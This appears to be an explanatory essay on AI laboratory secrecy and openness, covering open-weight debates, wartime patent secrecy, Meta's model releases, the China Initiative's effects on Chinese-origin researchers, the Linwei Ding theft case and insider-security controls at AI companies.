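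Mandatory tests would probably burden open models more than closed ones. A company whose closed model fails can add filters and try again, while a developer that plans to publish the weights can't rely on filters that users will remove. Amodei answers that tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and that new training methods may make them safer. His company also has an interest in the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, fear rules that entrench the largest companies.

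This dispute is more about access to finished models than about ideas. Even if Anthropic published all its training methods, a school in Kazakhstan would still have no assistant of its own until somebody paid to train one. A company could also address most of LeCun's political argument by releasing its weights while keeping its methods secret. Amodei's objection concerns weights and doesn't justify hiding training methods, which Anthropic keeps to itself for other reasons.

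### What secrecy costs

If LeCun is right, secrecy slows research. This is hard to test on AI laboratories because they don't reveal what they would have done otherwise, but a large episode of secrecy during the Second World War allows a better test.

From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret, with no right of appeal. The order halted the patent application, and the inventor could go to prison for talking about the invention. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied what happened to these inventions. The office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber, and cancelled nearly all of them at once in November 1945.

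Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, and secret patents went on to receive more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as others of the same type and year. Gross therefore could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, so he used the sudden end of the policy. A secret invention from 1940 or 1941 waited on average about two and a half years longer than usual for its patent, while one from 1945 waited hardly any longer. If secrecy discourages later inventors from building on an idea, the early secret patents should do worse than the late ones, after allowing for how ordinary patents of the same type and year did.

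Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the loss was in follow-on inventions that people would otherwise have made within a few years, and later generations of inventors did not neglect the secret patents. Firms that received many secrecy orders, especially small ones, also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy kept products off the market too. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as other new terms.

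These results support LeCun only modestly. Gross found no effect on citations in the full sample, and none among contractors in the research programme, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted partners. Sharing within a limited circle may avoid much of the harm of secrecy, although the contractors, unlike other firms, also had the government as a customer.

The study also gives evidence against the claim that ideas spread anyway. Gross followed 1,143 new technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents and in books than words from ordinary patents. Then their use jumped and stayed high, which suggests that the secrecy orders had kept the ideas out of public view. But Gross measured only public writing, not what spies knew. He left out the patents of the Manhattan Project,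 whose bomb designs reached the Soviet Union despite much stricter secrecy.

A secrecy order usually stopped a firm from selling its invention, whereas an AI company can hide its training method and still sell the resulting model. The loss to outsiders is more similar in the two cases, because they can't build on what they never see.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR read internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests.

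Readers cannot check most of the reasons for that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described what it had to leave out.

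LeCun's point about self-deception fits this case well. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. They might have been more certain if more people had examined it. But METR saw the evidence, so secrecy didn't prevent all outside review. And anyone who fears that AI is already improving too fast may be glad that Anthropic didn't show its competitors how to make faster progress.

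### What Meta did

In his 2023 testimony, LeCun said Meta believed in developing AI openly, "rather than behind closed doors by a handful of companies". Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 two months earlier, and followed with Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025. LeCun credits Llama 2 with starting the modern AI industry. But Llama 2's licence required companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users, in practice Meta's largest competitors, to get Meta's permission to use the model.

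In his open letter of July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that closed models would be stolen, but he also acknowledged Meta's commercial motive for openness. He wrote that Meta doesn't rely on selling access to models, so giving them away costs it much less than it would cost a company that does. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. He also said that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers adopted them as a standard.

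These reasons hold only while a company's models are not its business. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open, and in 2026 the company released closed models under the name Muse. Meanwhile, LeCun had tried to win Meta's leaders over to his idea of a jointly trained global model, but he told the United Nations that the attempt "didn't quite fly".

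Meta remained partly committed to openness. In July 2026, it joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In August it published an essay on the subject and released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Several signatories keep their best models closed, so signing committed them to very little.

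Meta's change of course weakens the claim that openness helps the company that practises it. Meta had released open models for years and knew better than anyone what it had gained from them, yet it chose to keep some of its next models closed. The change doesn't refute LeCun's arguments about science or democracy, which concern benefits to other people that a company can't count as revenue. Meta's mixture of open and closed models is also compatible with LeCun's concession in 2023. But he wanted the open model to be the foundation for the whole industry, and a company that decides case by case has good reason to withhold its most valuable model.

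## The fear that security drives would target researchers of Chinese origin

A laboratory that wants to hide its methods has to worry about the people who know them, and many of those people come from China. Some opponents of secrecy object to this more than to the secrecy itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ideas travel in people's heads, so a laboratory can guard its ideas only by vetting its people.
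2. Vetters seldom have specific evidence against anyone, so they fall back on national origin.
3. The last big American effort of this kind, the China Initiative, caught few spies and drove scientists away.
4. American AI depends on researchers from China, so a repeat would cost more than the secrets are worth.

Most of the evidence concerns the China Initiative, and nearly all of it comes from universities.

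### What the China Initiative did

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 (Kwok, 2022, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*). Its stated targets were economic espionage, hacking and trade secret theft. The department never defined what counted as an Initiative case, so journalists had to count the cases themselves. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review found 77 cases with 148 individual defendants, 130 of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. That figure makes the programme look weaker than it was, because most of the cases were still open, some of them against accused hackers living in China.

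Cases against academics were a minority and differed from the rest. The magazine classed 23 of the 77 cases as matters of "research integrity", mostly about whether a scientist had told a university or funding agency about a Chinese post, grant or recruitment programme. By 2020 these made up about half of the new cases. Agencies have good reasons to ask about such ties, which can create conflicts of interest or lead them to pay twice for the same work, but failing to disclose a tie is very different from spying.

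The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and an American citizen. The FBI arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors charged him with hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for an Energy Department grant. They also pointed to $19 million from a Chinese university, but that money was for a collaboration with MIT, not for Chen personally. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials said the grant application had not required him to disclose the affiliations.

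Other academic cases failed too. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. In July of that year, prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting Chinese researchers accused of concealing military ties. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2022, but courts later threw out all his convictions. Prosecutors won some cases. Song Guo Zheng, a medical researcher at Ohio State, went to prison for lying about Chinese funding, and a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent. None of these professors was charged with espionage.

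The Initiative did catch spies outside the universities. In November 2021, a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. The criticism that the programme "caught few spies" is therefore fair for the prosecutions of professors but too harsh for the programme as a whole.

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), he said that real security concerns had driven the department's actions, and that the Chinese government still stood apart from other threats. But he said that grouping the cases under one label had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with family ties there differently. He also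 worried about discouraging scientific research. His division would review future academic cases, weighing the evidence of intent and whether a civil or administrative remedy would be enough.

Some members of Congress want the programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a similar one called the "CCP Initiative", but the Senate did not take it up.

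### Did it drive scientists away?

In the winter of 2021–22, Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. *Caught in the Crossfire*, published in 2023, reports that 72 per cent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

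These answers show that fear was common, but the percentages are less reliable than they look. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the Initiative, helped organise the survey, and worried people were probably more likely to take part. Many of those who thought about leaving may also never leave.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, used a difference-in-differences design to measure people's behavior. This design compares changes in one group with changes in a similar group over the same years. An algorithm picked out ethnically Chinese researchers by name from online CVs and publication records. If their chances of studying in America had moved in step with everyone else's until 2016 and then fell behind, something particular to that group probably caused the gap.

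The sample contained about 129,000 people who started science or engineering doctorates worldwide between 2008 and 2019, 24 per cent of them in the United States. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students' chance of enrolling in the United States fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students, a drop equal to 15 per cent of the average enrolment rate. The decline was largest among students from top universities. Those who would otherwise have enrolled in the United States mostly went to other English-speaking countries rather than staying in China. Ethnically Chinese students who graduated in the United States became 4 per cent less likely to take their first job there.

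The researchers matched ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States with others who had similar careers before the break. The Chinese group's output fell by 8 per cent in all journals and 11 per cent in American ones, and its members became 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. China-based scientists who had relied heavily on American research showed no significant drop in output, although Chinese teams cited less of it than before. These results give little support to the idea that tension would slow China down.

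The China Initiative can't explain all of the declines, which began about two years before it. The study treats everything that changed from 2016 as one event, including campaign rhetoric, visa restrictions, the trade war and public opinion. The declines also appeared among ethnically Chinese students educated outside China, and they were steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states. Applications from Chinese students fell sharply at one university in a Republican-leaning state but not at one in a Democratic-leaning state. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were reacting more to perceived hostility than to any particular rule. The data stop in 2019, and the study uses CVs posted online by people who publish more than those who don't post theirs.

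An AI company can't undo a hostile national mood by treating its own staff well, and a security drive might frighten people away even if no one is prosecuted. But findings from universities may not carry over to companies. Flynn and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which found that skilled Chinese immigrants in private companies worked harder as tensions rose.

### How much American AI depends on them

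The frontier laboratories don't publish where their researchers come from, so the usual figures cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 27 per cent of those working at American institutions in 2019 had taken their first degree in China. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the share at 38 per cent for 2022. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, seven of the 11 researchers it announced as new hires came from China. Star recruits like these are the sort of people a laboratory least wants to lose, though they are not a typical sample.

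Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. That is close to the long-term stay rate of about 90 per cent for Chinese students who take American doctorates. So the China Initiative, the pandemic and the trade war did not produce an exodus from American AI, despite what people said in surveys. However, the sample is small, and the study classes people by where their employer has its headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed.

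Some of those who left were very able, including Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. The Hoover Institution found a similar pattern at DeepSeek, where the 80 researchers with a past American affiliation are the most cited group, and most of them now work in China. But more than half of DeepSeek's researchers with known careers have never worked or studied outside Chinese institutions, so China would have strong laboratories even if nobody had returned.

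A fall in new arrivals is a bigger worry than departures. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of China's best students now stay in China from the start, partly because the work there has become so good. The Chinese-educated share in America still rose between 2019 and 2022, probably because China was producing many more top researchers. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know how many people commit economic espionage, but that he found it hard to imagine thefts as large as these researchers' contribution, which he put at a quarter to a third of American AI research. That comparison is right if the choice is between having these researchers and losing them, but a laboratory choosing between lax and careful security needs to know how many would leave because of careful security, and nobody has measured that.

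### Screening at the laboratories

AI companies are scrutinizing their own staff more closely. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI's count rose from nine to 22 in a year, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) ("Silicon Valley giants rush to hire insider-threat experts"). The advertised jobs involve searching activity logs, watching for sensitive data leaving the company and interviewing employees. Huxiu also reports that security officers recommend lie-detector tests and checks on people's finances and social contacts.

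None of this shows that the laboratories single out Chinese staff, and the job descriptions don't mention origin. The argument that they will do so rests mainly on an imperfect analogy with universities. The professors in the Initiative's cases mostly did research they meant to publish, whereas laboratories have real secrets to lose. Laboratories also have a strong reason not to insult researchers, because they compete fiercely for the same few. But prosecutors had to prove their cases in court, which is how the public learned that many were weak, whereas a company can quietly reject an applicant or leave an employee off a project. American law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but it is hard for people to challenge such decisions if they never learn of them.

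Yao Shunyu, a physicist who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's "anti-China statements" accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision to leave. He objected to public statements, not to vetting, and he went to another American company, but Anthropic still lost him and whatever he had learned there.

Other insiders think the laboratories worry too little. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he was 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an October 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi. He may be right, but his estimate doesn't help a manager decide about any one person. Suppose a laboratory has 1,200 employees of Chinese origin, three of whom are spies, and gives them all a lie-detector test that catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people. The test would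 catch two or three spies and flag about 60 innocent colleagues. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the laboratory treats the people it flags. Speaking to them discreetly would do limited harm, but ruining their careers would repeat the worst of the Initiative.

### The theft at Google

Defenders of tighter security can point to the theft by Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips to train large models. According to The Wire China's account of the trial evidence, he pasted confidential material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. He took more than 14,000 pages while preparing to run a startup in China. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone.

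In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge thought the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

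Ding's case proves that insiders steal AI secrets, but it is poor evidence for vetting by origin. He had been at Google for three years before his first upload, so a check when he was hired would probably have found nothing. Google missed later signs that had nothing to do with his birthplace. His laptop was connecting from China while an intern swiped his badge in California. In December 2023 an investigator noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. The investigator took his word that he wasn't looking for another job, had him sign a statement that he had deleted the files, and closed the matter. Google learned the rest from an outside tip about his pitch to investors in Beijing.

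Ding also took documents, which are easier to guard than ideas. When his business partner in China asked about confidentiality, he replied that Google's documents were "subject to such requirements, but knowledge is not" once an employee has left. American law treats an engineer's general skills roughly this way, though not a trade secret he has memorised. Logging can catch someone who uploads files, but not a researcher who remembers why a method works and takes a job elsewhere.

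### Pressure on relatives

The Chinese government can threaten people through their families. Olsen gave the example of Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to force certain Chinese nationals to return to China. According to the indictment, agents threatened one victim's daughter online and brought his elderly father to the United States to warn him that the family would suffer if he refused. The campaign aimed to bring people back, not to obtain secrets, but the same methods could work on an engineer.

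The risk of coercion does depend on something close to origin, because an employee whose parents live in Shanghai is easier to threaten than one whose parents live in Ohio. But ancestry is a bad measure of that risk, since it would cast suspicion on an American whose grandparents left China and miss a European with a Chinese spouse or large debts. A laboratory could instead ask all employees what could be used to pressure them, and offer confidential help to anyone a foreign government approaches. Employees who expect suspicion will be slow to ask for that help. Olsen made a similar point when he said that lost trust alienates the communities Beijing targets.

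### Security that applies to everyone

Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that laboratories can vet people according to risk and still recruit the world's best researchers. Other controls require no judgement about a person's background. A company can give each employee access only to the files a project requires, block uploads to private accounts, log who opens what, and require two people to approve any copying of model weights. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted several such measures. While the company was developing o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices.

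Such rules also cover threats that a focus on China would miss. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) notes that he has not been charged with foreign espionage.

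These controls largely answer the claim that security must rely on national origin. They protect code, documents and weights regardless of where anyone was born, and they reduce the number of people who know any one method. But people still have to choose who joins that small group and which alerts to pursue. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, so its investigators must ignore nearly all of them. If they examine alerts more closely when the name is Chinese, the process is biased even though the software is neutral. A company could check for this by having reviewers assess alerts with the names removed, and by comparing how often it investigates similar behaviour in different groups.

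AI laboratories can still tighten security without considering researchers' origin. In December 2026, Mehta reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that outside assessments had placed both companies below Level 3 of a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND designed that level to protect model weights against criminal gangs and insiders, and most of its requirements are access limits, monitoring and hardened systems that apply to every employee.
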